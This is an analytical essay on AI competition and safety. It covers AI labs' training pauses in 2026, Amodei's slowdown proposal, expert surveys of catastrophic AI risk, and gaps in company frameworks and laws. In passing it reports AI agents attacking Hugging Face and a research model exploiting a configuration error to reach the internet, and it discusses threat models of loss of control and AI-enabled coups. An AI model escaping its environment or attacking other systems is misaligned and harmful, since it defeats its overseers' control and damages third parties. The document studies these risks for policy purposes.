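Whether a careful company lowers the total risk by quitting the race depends on how its rival responds. Suppose a careful and a careless company are equally likely to build the decisive system, and the careful one has a 10% chance of causing a disaster while the careless one has a 50% chance. The total risk is 30%. If the careful company stops and nothing else changes, the risk rises to 50%. But the careless company may be careless partly because it has a strong rival. If it took more time without one, and its chance of causing a disaster fell to 25%, the careful company's departure would lower the total risk from 30% to 25%.

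So the argument holds only if a careful company does little to speed up the others. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has since conceded that being ahead also accelerates the field.

Anthropic now promises to delay in only two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon build a highly capable model. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument. It will then delay until it matches them. If one competitor adopts a better safeguard, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but won't necessarily delay.

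One careless competitor is enough to cancel the second promise. If Anthropic has four relevant competitors and each has an independent 80% chance of meeting the standard, the chance that all four meet it is only 41%. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, includes an appendix of commitments that depend on competitors.

The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outside observers concluded Anthropic had broken its word. In the LessWrong discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter recalled more than a dozen times when employees had said the old policy bound the company. That is one person's memory of private conversations, but it fits the 2023 text.

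The new policy also complicates the view that competition forced the change. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer pauses while careless ones race on, "has not yet arisen". In a post the same day, Anthropic (2026) added that it had introduced its current level of safeguards alone and at reasonable cost, but expected higher levels to be different. One security standard in its earlier plans, meant to stop the most capable states from stealing a model, is not currently possible according to the research organisation RAND, and would probably need help from national security agencies.

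The post also gave two reasons for the change that have little to do with competition. Tests could not establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which weakened the case for asking others to act, and governments had moved slowly.

### OpenAI's pauses

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused some of its model training. Its agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, and it had early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might be capable of extremely dangerous cyberattacks. On 18 August, the company announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. OpenAI was also keeping its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it tested its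 safeguards in smaller runs.

OpenAI reported great cost and delays to its research. Monitoring alone added roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. The company accepted the expense and delays without any promise that its competitors would do the same.

Most of the benefit didn't depend on competitors either, because agents that aren't running can't break into another company's systems, whatever Google or Anthropic is doing. OpenAI's choices mainly determined the danger from its own agents, as they had in July. The pause did much less to reduce the danger that somebody else would build a similar system, which OpenAI's leaders also had in mind. Its chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, spoke of an urgency to advance and to prepare for the same kind of development elsewhere, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

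A second pause followed in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. OpenAI suspended the training and internal use of its most capable models, and had teams of agents look for ways out of its restricted research environments. They found several, including previously unknown flaws in open-source software, and OpenAI fixed them. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that work resumed on 1 October.

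Three days before the restart, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning. The company was still working on a framework for such documents, so it alone decided when the work was good enough, under rules it had not finished writing. This doesn't prove that the restart was unsafe, since OpenAI had just tested and repaired its systems.

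Judging by BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the public learned of the restart only on 23 October, more than three weeks after it happened. In the two-team race model, restraint removes most of the danger only if the rival notices it. A rival that relied on OpenAI's announcements would have believed during those weeks that training was still paused.

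OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 18 November, cites the model as one that the company held back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Holding back a release protects the public from misuse of the model, but it gives less protection against a model that escapes during training or testing, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did.

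### The call to slow down together

The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" appeared in July. Two months later, Amodei (2026) linked to it in his own proposal, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and he feared that within six to twelve months a group of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet.

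He had thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers. By 2026 researchers could learn a great deal from existing models, and he believed an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan had three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators access similar to its own employees', companies in democracies would coordinate on standards and limits, and governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step. The second might need government support, partly because the law restricts some forms of coordination between competitors.

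Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match the commitment on evaluators. Elon Musk endorsed the call but expected research to continue, and suggested companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. The Indian outlet ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed to a model Meta had delayed over safety concerns.

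The companies' leaders had agreed on a direction, but the United States and China, the two states best placed to impose a common limit, had not. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

### What followed by December

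Anthropic took a larger step at the end of November. It paused the general release of new frontier models and delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. Amodei said no safety incident had caused the delay and the company had used the time to move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 problems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

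The company also promised to wait 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it for research on more capable models. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days.

| Company | What it held back | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its Mythos model | February to June 2026 |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning for models meant for release | Two weeks, ending by mid-August |
| OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October |
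| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Still held back on 18 November |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November |
| Anthropic | Use of each new frontier model to improve later ones | 14 days per model |

The mathematician Olle Häggström found the 14-day rule hopelessly inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that six more generations of models would follow once AI could improve itself. Six waits of 14 days would total 12 weeks, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months. These totals are upper limits on the delay, because older models could continue the same research during each wait.

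It is hard to tell whether any rival slowed down in response. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). This is thin evidence, because the site reposts other outlets' news and Google may have trained the models long before releasing them. Still, nothing suggests that Google followed Anthropic. OpenAI did slow down, but its first pause, in August, came before Amodei's essay, and a failure in its own systems set off the second.

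The commitment to outside evaluators has done better. In October, Anthropic agreed to an assessment by METR, which had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. The next month, METR published its finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. But thezvi complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have not given evaluators the full access an employee has, partly because they want to protect their trade secrets.

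Outsiders also can't check the length of Anthropic's delay, because they never saw the original schedule. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that the company was the only source for both dates and that it kept releasing products in the meantime. The post also mentions good evidence that some delay took place. In October, before selling shares to the public, Anthropic said in a document for investors that it had put off pretraining for more than a month, and a false statement in such a document carries legal risk.

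### How much a leader can delay

A delay by the leading company has a different effect from a delay by one of its followers. Let $L$ be the leader's advantage over the second company, measured in time, and $d$ the length of its delay. If the second company neither speeds up nor slows down, the most advanced system in the world arrives later by

$$\min(d, L)$$

If the leading company is three months ahead, a six-week delay holds back the whole frontier by six weeks and leaves the company with half its lead. A six-month delay holds back the frontier by only three months, and the second-place company leads for the other three. A delay by a company that isn't leading doesn't slow the frontier, although it may make that company's own systems safer.

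Amodei called the six-week delay very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. By that estimate, a company with a typical lead could also delay six weeks without falling behind. Competition explains why Anthropic wouldn't wait a year, but not why it chose six weeks over ten. Longer delays are possible. In October, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model for about four months and had probably given up much of a several-month lead.

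But each delay shortens a company's lead. After the six-week delay in the example, the company is six weeks ahead, and a second delay of the same length would use up the rest. The company also can't be sure how large $L$ is, because rivals keep their unreleased models secret. Repeated restraint therefore depends on rivals delaying too, even if the first delay doesn't.

### Constraint or excuse

On one reading of this record, competition leaves each company very little freedom. Anthropic dropped its unconditional pledge because others might not stop, and its own waiting period is less than a quarter of the shortest one it recommends for everyone. OpenAI's two pauses in training lasted two weeks and 11 days. Anthropic warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and cost it revenue. If competition constrains the leaders of these companies this much,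 replacing one of them would change little, and the risk comes mainly from system dynamics.

On the other reading, leaders have a good deal of freedom and cite competition when they don't want to use that freedom. Dave Karpf, a critic of the technology industry, makes part of this case in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He accepts that a commercial race makes the dangers worse, but he insists that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable and notes that the company asking for a slower race is winning it. Anthropic's shares rose by 7–8% on the day its delay made headlines. Index funds had to buy the stock that day for unrelated reasons, so the rise doesn't show that investors welcomed the delay, but there is no sign that the delay lowered the share price.

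Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that the risks depend heavily on the choices of AI's builders and the societies that govern it. He calls the race to the bottom real, but believes that a responsible company can start a "race to the top". His main example is recruitment. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then nearly always take more interest in the practice. Thezvi worries that some recruits name a practice mainly to please their new employer.

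Better evidence for Amodei's view is that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety policies within months of Anthropic's in 2023. But the British government was asking AI companies to publish such policies at about the same time, which could also explain this. So far, rivals have matched the least burdensome measures, such as written policies and visiting evaluators. No competitor is known to have matched the six weeks of lost training, a far greater burden.

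Amodei gives three reasons for rejecting a complete pause: authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, the benefits of AI are great, and he believes people can build it safely. Only the first is about competition. Thezvi therefore wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined it. A leader who would still refuse can't give competition as the main reason for continuing.

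### Evidence that would separate the readings

Support for binding rules is one sign that a company is trapped by competition, since such a company should welcome a limit that applies to everyone. Amodei does ask for one. But an established company might also like rules that keep out smaller rivals, and Freedom Bunker reports that Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, made this accusation about Amodei's plan. A company's support for a rule that restricted it more than its competitors, such as a waiting period that applied only to whoever was in the lead, would be stronger evidence.

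Comparing companies under similar pressure would also help. Cruise put two operators in each car, which helped to show that Uber had a choice. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all cut a safety measure when the race tightened, competition would be the natural explanation. If one kept the measure and lost few customers or staff, the others would have less of an excuse. The comparison requires planned and actual dates for each training run, which embedded evaluators could record in confidence before a delay begins.

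Company records could show which alternatives leaders considered. If Anthropic's board discussed a three-month delay and rejected it because a named rival was about to overtake the company, that would support the first reading. If nobody proposed a delay longer than six weeks, that would support the second.

Amodei has promised to extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with progress on safety and security by January. If the evaluators publish their own judgement of that progress before training starts, outsiders will be able to see whether the company waited for enough progress or only until the scheduled date.

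## Surveys of expert judgement

Outsiders rarely see the internal records that could show how far competition constrains a company, and there has been no series of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a rate. Researchers have therefore asked experts for their judgement. Three surveys between 2020 and 2025 covered both risks from actors' choices and emergent risks.

### Two early surveys

*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021) reports the answers of 75 researchers in AI safety and governance, out of 135 contacted in August 2020. The survey asked them to suppose that AI had led to an existential catastrophe, and to estimate how likely each of five scenarios was to be the cause: a takeover by one superintelligent system, the two parts of Christiano's *What failure looks like*, a war made worse by AI, and deliberate misuse of AI outside such a war.

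The median answers for the five scenarios were all between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other scenarios" was 20%. Respondents gave these figures on the assumption that AI causes an existential catastrophe, so they are shares of the total risk. A 10% share for misuse means a 0.5% risk from misuse to someone who puts the total risk at 5%, and a 5% risk to someone who puts the total at 50%.

Although the medians were similar, the researchers disagreed a lot. For every scenario, at least one researcher gave a probability of 70% or more, yet 64% of the researchers gave 10% or less to at least three scenarios. Their confidence in their answers was also low, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 (answers picked at random) to 6 (as certain as the odds of a fair die).

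Most respondents (69%) had lowered their estimate for the scenario with a single superintelligent system since entering the field. Clarke and colleagues note that these respondents may have come to expect some other disaster first, so the change does not necessarily show a move towards emergent risk. The definition of a catastrophe also caused confusion because it included any that humanity could have avoided by handling AI differently, even a nuclear war that a well-designed AI would have prevented if built in time. One respondent recalled not knowing whether to count such cases.

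These answers are dated, because the researchers gave them before Critch published the Production Web, before ChatGPT, and before AI agents broke into computers. The 20% for "other scenarios" is still a useful warning that a survey with a fixed list can leave out scenarios respondents have in mind, most of which nobody had publicly described in this case.

Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022), in *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, came closer to distinguishing actors' choices from system dynamics. They divided AI risk into misuse, accidents, structural risk and agential risk, which comes from AI systems that pursue goals on their own. They asked people to rate 47 possible features of the future, such as an arms race or a sudden jump in AI abilities, and received 79 sets of ratings for likelihood and 42 for impact on society and security. The respondents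 ranged from specialists to people with only basic knowledge of the subject.

The questionnaire had no item for agential risk as a whole, so the closest is AI systems seeking power. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average ratings were:

| Item | Likelihood | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse is the dominant risk | 62 | 71 |
| Failures of AI systems are the dominant risk | 74 | 68 |
| Structural risk is the dominant risk | 61 | 58 |
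| AI systems seek power | 65 | 84 |
| Countries enter an AI arms race | 67 | 86 |
| Technology companies monopolise AI | 63 | 71 |

Structural risk has the lowest ratings in the table, but an arms race, which is a standard example of a structural cause, received the second-highest impact rating of all 47 items. The questionnaire listed the arms race as a separate item and described structural risk as subtle changes to society, declining values and a greater chance of military escalation. The way a questionnaire divides up risks can therefore determine which kind looks worse.

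The likelihood ratings aren't probabilities either. Only one class of risk can be dominant, but the ratings for the three classes add up to 197. Kilian and colleagues told respondents to judge each item separately and presented the task as a ranking exercise, not a forecast. The one-point gap between misuse (62) and structural risk (61) therefore means very little.

### A panel of 272 experts

In the largest of the three surveys, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked directly for probabilities. They questioned 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their answers. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three.

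For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments take no additional measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to address these risks.

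Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters varied from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. The table gives their average estimates of the chance of catastrophic harm by 2030, with 95% intervals where available. "Competitive dynamics" is the survey's term for a race between developers or states, and "power centralisation" corresponds to power concentration.

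| Risk | Experts in this area | Business as usual | With mitigation | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% | 43% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% | 39% |
| Misaligned AI | 125 | about 17% | 9% | 47% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% | 58% |

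Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. With mitigation, five were still above 10%: the first three in the table, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%).

### What counted as catastrophic

These percentages are high partly because the survey counts events far milder than an existential catastrophe. An event qualifies if it causes more than a million deaths, about one person in 8,000, or a financial loss of more than \$100 billion, as Hurricane Katrina did. Carlsmith's threshold for damage from power-seeking AI was ten times that financial loss, and even damage on that scale was only one step on the way to an existential catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at \$10 billion, but raised it because some of the risks already caused more damage than that every year.

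The estimates depend heavily on how catastrophe is defined. Saeri and colleagues compare their results with forecasting tournaments that set the threshold at 800 million deaths. Forecasters in those tournaments put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%. Some of the gap between the two sets of results comes from who answered, but much of it must come from the different definitions.

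The top level of harm also includes the global collapse of democracy and authoritarian lock-in. This level combines very different outcomes for a long-term planner, because countries could recover from a \$100 billion loss in a few years but might never recover from lock-in. Saeri and colleagues concede that lock-in might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. If experts on power centralisation were often thinking of lock-in, their 11% could be a more serious warning than the 12% for weapons and cyberattacks.

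The study ranks the risks by average severity, which hides some of these differences. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, an online chart from the group behind the study, shows how the average works. Each level of harm counts from 1 to 5, weighted by its probability. A risk with a 20% chance of negligible harm, 30% of minor, 30% of substantial, 15% of severe and 5% of catastrophic harm scores

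$$0.2 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 2 + 0.3 \times 3 + 0.15 \times 4 + 0.05 \times 5 = 2.55$$

Dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, and weapons and cyberattacks tied for the highest average score in the survey, at 3.49, although respondents gave competitive dynamics a noticeably lower chance of catastrophe than the other two. The average treats the step from negligible to minor harm as equal to the step from severe to catastrophic, even though the second step could be the difference between thousands of deaths and human extinction. Planners who care most about irreversible harm should therefore look at the catastrophic level separately.

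### Why race risk fell further

Under business as usual, the experts gave power centralisation and competitive dynamics similar chances of causing a catastrophe. With mitigation, their estimates fell by about 10 percentage points for competitive dynamics but only 7 for power centralisation. Saeri and colleagues point out that a risk with a higher starting estimate has more room to fall. Power centralisation started higher, so this can't explain why its estimate fell less.

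The experts' comments suggest a better explanation. One called power centralisation perhaps the most stubborn risk, because AI developers are often best placed to capture the technology's benefits. Saeri and colleagues also mention economies of scale in computing and how commercial and political power reinforce each other. A company could pass every safety test and still end up with most of the power. By contrast, the survey defines competitive dynamics mainly in terms of the release of unsafe systems, which safety rules address directly.

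However, the mitigation scenario assumes away much of what makes a race hard to stop. It supposes that organisations and governments make an effort, when the usual difficulty is that each is waiting for the others. The 7% is the chance of catastrophe if they do act, and the survey didn't ask how likely that was. Suppose there is a 50% chance of effective action against power centralisation, but only a 20% chance of effective action against a race. Using the survey's averages, the overall risks are then

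$$0.5 \times 11\% + 0.5 \times 18.0\% = 14.5\% \quad \text{for power centralisation}$$

$$0.2 \times 7\% + 0.8 \times 16.6\% \approx 14.7\% \quad \text{for competitive dynamics}$$

and the apparent advantage of competitive dynamics is gone.

Saeri and colleagues kept the description of mitigations short because they worried that details, such as a share of national income, would influence the answers. They acknowledge that experts may therefore have imagined different policies. One might have pictured voluntary testing and another a binding treaty, and experts on competition may have tended to imagine stronger measures than experts on power did.

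The difference between the two falls in severity ratings is also small for groups of this size. The 68 experts on competition and the 80 on power were at least partly different people, and their business-as-usual intervals overlap almost completely. Statistical tests confirmed that mitigation lowered the experts' severity ratings for every risk, but didn't compare the size of the fall between risks. The survey is therefore only weak evidence that races respond better to mitigation than power centralisation does.

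### Overlapping categories

The survey's categories don't match the distinction between actor-choice and emergent risk. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers both lone attackers who misuse a public model and states' autonomous weapons programmes, which may be part of an arms race. "Power centralisation" could cover either a coup by one leader or the gradual growth of a few companies.

The categories also overlap. If a company in a race released a system that helped someone make a biological weapon, the deaths could count under competitive dynamics, dangerous capabilities, or weapons and cyberattacks. Because of this overlap, the total risk can't be calculated from the 24 figures, and Saeri and colleagues warn against trying. If 18 risks each had an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 85%. But if every catastrophe also counted under dangerous capabilities,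 the total would be only 21.5%.

In terms of the counterfactual test, the business-as-usual figure is an estimate of $p$, the risk as things stand. The mitigation figure is roughly $p_S$, because it is for a scenario in which many organisations and governments change their behaviour at once. The survey has no estimate of $p_i$, the risk if one actor alone behaves differently, so it does not show what one developer could achieve. The estimate for competitive dynamics fell by about 10 points, as expected of an emergent risk, but the estimates for weapons and cyberattacks fell by almost as much.

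The experts did rate how responsible different actors were for each risk. For most risks, they gave the highest ratings to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. These ratings don't provide the missing estimate, because they apply to developers as a group. Saeri and colleagues also say they didn't distinguish between who could act, who should act, and whose action would be decisive.

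MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the study team's own summary, addresses the question more directly. It argues that even if one country regulates AI with dangerous capabilities, the world might still be at risk if others don't. This is a reasonable argument about $p_i$ for a country, but it is the researchers' interpretation, and the experts gave no numerical estimate of it.

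### Multi-agent risks

The survey had a separate category for multi-agent risks, including conflict and collusion between AI systems, failures that spread from one system to another, and selection pressures. With mitigation, the average chance of catastrophe from these risks was between 5% and 10%, since all 24 risks stayed at or above 5% and multi-agent risks were not among the five above 10%. Their average severity under business as usual was also not among the five highest.

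One expert quoted in IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* was more worried than that ranking suggests. The expert imagined 100 or 200 linked agents spread across the United States, Europe and Asia, and said that nobody would know what was going on. After the attack on Hugging Face, investigators could reconstruct much of what the agents had done because a single company held the records. This would have been much harder with agents from several companies on three continents.

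The panel finished before that attack, so its answers can't reflect it. The experts also disagreed about who should be responsible for multi-agent risks, for example whether that should include companies that only supply computing power. Saeri and colleagues see this mainly as a disagreement about values, which more data wouldn't settle.

### Averages of beliefs

The survey percentages describe what experts believe, not how often catastrophes happen. The 95% intervals indicate how much the average might vary between similar groups of experts. They do not account for errors that all the experts share, so the true risk from competitive dynamics could be well outside its interval of 12.0% to 21.6%.

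A few very high answers can also pull up an average. If nine experts say 5% and one says 75%, the average is 12%, a figure none of them gave. This happened in the 2020 survey, where the averages for the five scenarios were 15% to 18%, several points above the medians. Saeri and colleagues also report averages, and say their experts disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe. On misaligned AI, some thought harm could quickly become catastrophic, while others argued that AI systems had no goals of their own. The 9% average with mitigation may not represent either group.

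People who agree to take a survey about AI risk may be more worried than other experts, and specialists in a particular risk may be the most worried about it. The panel's answers to another question show some sign of the second effect. When all the experts chose their three greatest concerns from the full list, weapons and cyberattacks came first (26.8%) and power centralisation second (23.5%). Competitive dynamics was not in the top five, although the specialists had given it the joint highest severity. The specialists may have exaggerated the danger of their own subject or understood it better than the other experts.

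Expertise in a subject doesn't guarantee good forecasts about it. Kilian and colleagues cite a historical analysis that found that earlier predictions about AI had a poor record. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their experts have no record of accurate forecasting, and that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters, who have done unusually well in forecasting competitions. This is a reason to suspect that the panel's figures are too high, but it isn't proof, because superforecasters earned their reputations on questions whose outcomes were soon known, and nobody has a record of predicting AI catastrophes.

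Saeri and colleagues say that their results agree with forecasting platforms to within a factor of ten. That is a loose standard, since an estimate of 3% would agree with one of 20%. Events up to September 2030 will be a better check, but not a decisive one. Five years without a catastrophe would be strong evidence that the panel was too pessimistic if the risks were independent, but the panel's own figures would make such a period quite likely if the risks overlapped almost completely.

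A later survey could avoid some of these problems by naming a specific policy and asking the same experts about every risk. It could use the waiting period that Amodei wants the law to impose before a company uses a new model for AI research. Experts would estimate the chance of a catastrophe if nothing changed, if only the leading developer waited 60 days, and if every developer had to wait 60 days. These estimates would correspond to $p$, $p_i$ and $p_S$ for the same risk.

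## What current safety plans and laws cover

The 60-day waiting period that Amodei wants is still a proposal. The plans and laws that companies and governments have adopted mostly deal with one developer or one model at a time.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* explicitly excludes structural risks. These are harms that arise when several people, organisations or AI systems interact, and that nobody could have prevented by correcting only one person or system. This category is almost the same as emergent risk. The paper excludes these risks because each often needs its own approach and because it is hard for a developer to create new norms or institutions.

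Two of Google's main competitors set out their own rules, OpenAI in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Anthropic in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The European Union has its AI Act and a voluntary code of practice that helps developers comply with it. Illinois passed a law, SB 315, in July 2026. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by an expert panel under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, summarises the evidence for governments. Two arrangements from September 2026 involve competitors directly: an accord between the White House and six technology companies, and a dialogue between the United States and China.

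| Document | Main risks named | Who is bound | What triggers action | Harm from interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* | Misuse, misalignment, mistakes, structural risks | Nobody (it is a research plan) | Tests that find a dangerous capability | Defined, then left out of scope |
| OpenAI's framework | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | OpenAI, voluntarily | A model reaches a "High" or "Critical" level | Not covered |
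| Anthropic's policy | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned AI, automated research | Anthropic, voluntarily | Capability thresholds, and a risk report every 3–6 months | Partly, through comparison with competitors |
| EU AI Act and code | Weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | Computing power used in training, or a decision by the European Commission | Partly, from one developer's side |
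| International AI Safety Report | Malicious use, malfunctions, effects on jobs and human autonomy | Nobody | Nothing | Described, without any duty to act |
| Illinois SB 315 | Defined catastrophic risks | Mainly frontier developers with revenue over \$500 million | New models, serious incidents, a yearly audit | Only if incident reports reveal it |
| White House accord | Models that enter computer systems unexpectedly | Six companies, voluntarily | Deadlines in December 2026 and January 2027 | Not directly |
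| US–China dialogue | Serious AI incidents, loss of human control | Two governments, without a treaty | A serious incident | Misunderstandings between the two states |

### Thresholds for a single model

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI's framework applies only to capabilities that are plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and immediate or irreversible. The ability to help someone build a biological weapon could meet all five criteria. The gradual loss of human influence might be severe and irreversible, but it isn't a capability of any model, and a test of one model can't measure it.

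Measurable thresholds can lead to action. In early August 2026, after several days of testing its forthcoming model Astra, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), and the finding contributed to its pause in training. Later that month, Axios reported that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules, so the 2025 framework may soon change.

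*OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) reports that the framework also lets OpenAI change its requirements if another laboratory releases a high-risk system without similar protections. OpenAI promised to announce any such change and to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. These promises limit the damage, but if every developer had the same clause, one careless release could loosen safeguards across the industry.

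Anthropic has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, with one covering help to people with basic training and the other covering help to well-funded teams designing new weapons. The third concerns AI systems that companies rely on heavily and that could carry out sabotage. The fourth concerns automated research, and Anthropic would consider it reached if its models could replace all its research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI doubled the pace of progress.

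For each threshold, the policy separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry. At the fourth threshold, Anthropic recommends that developers prevent even malicious insiders, including the chief executive, from using AI to cause a catastrophe. This would close one route to an AI-enabled coup, in which someone senior at an AI company secretly makes a model loyal to them. But Anthropic doesn't promise to follow the industry recommendations if other developers don't.

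Anthropic's policy comes closer than OpenAI's to addressing combined risk. If Anthropic concludes that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, but goes ahead partly because its own contribution is small, it must compare its models and safeguards with its competitors', explain the benefits of continuing, and report what it has done to encourage regulation. If its small contribution is a major reason for the decision, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the report.

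Anthropic calls this a marginal risk analysis. It resembles the counterfactual test, with the company estimating its own $p - p_i$. But every developer can honestly arrive at a small number. If an attacker could use any of five similar models and has a 10% chance of success with each, withdrawing one model leaves the chance at 10%, so all five developers could report a marginal risk of zero. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge high absolute risk, which should make the problem visible, but this doesn't make anyone responsible for reducing the total risk.

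### What "systemic risk" means in European law

Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models, significantly affects the EU market and can spread at scale. The market effect can come from a model's reach, or from harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. This differs from the term's usual meaning in finance, where it refers to the risk that one bank's failure could bring down others.

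The EU AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. The European Commission can also designate models below that level. Providers of these models have to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

A risk can therefore be systemic in law and still depend on one person's choice, as when a chemist uses a powerful model to make a weapon. The pricing programs at two German petrol stations raised prices through their interaction, but this is not legally a systemic risk because neither program is a general-purpose model. Ten general-purpose models that each took $9 \times 10^{24}$ operations to train would all fall below the threshold for the presumption, though together they would have used nine times that amount.

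The code of practice focuses on four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It also directs developers to look for other risks, and lists a model's tendency to collude or come into conflict with other AI systems as a possible source. A regulator could use this provision to ask a developer how its model interacts with other AI systems. The answer would be incomplete, because the developer can test its model with copies of itself or with models sold to the public, but not with a competitor's unreleased agents.

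Company frameworks and laws also shape each other. Williams and Freund note that the companies' frameworks served as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the EU. OpenAI (2026), in turn, published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices fit California's law and the European code. Basing laws on company frameworks gives regulators rules that companies know how to follow, but a gap in the frameworks can easily become a gap in the law.

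The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "systemic risks" in another sense, to mean broad effects on work and human autonomy. These are much closer to emergent risks, since no single company decides how many jobs AI will replace across an economy. The report can inform governments about such a trend, but it makes no policy recommendations and doesn't oblige them to respond.

### Audits in Illinois

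Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, an AI safety law, in early July 2026. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), the act goes further than the earlier laws in California and New York by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits start a year later (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*, 2026).

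Illinois SB0315 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and update it annually, according to the summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The framework must cover catastrophic risks, cybersecurity, outside evaluations and the use of models inside the company. Developers must also report on new models before release and report critical safety incidents. Covering internal use matters because most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were copies of an unreleased model.

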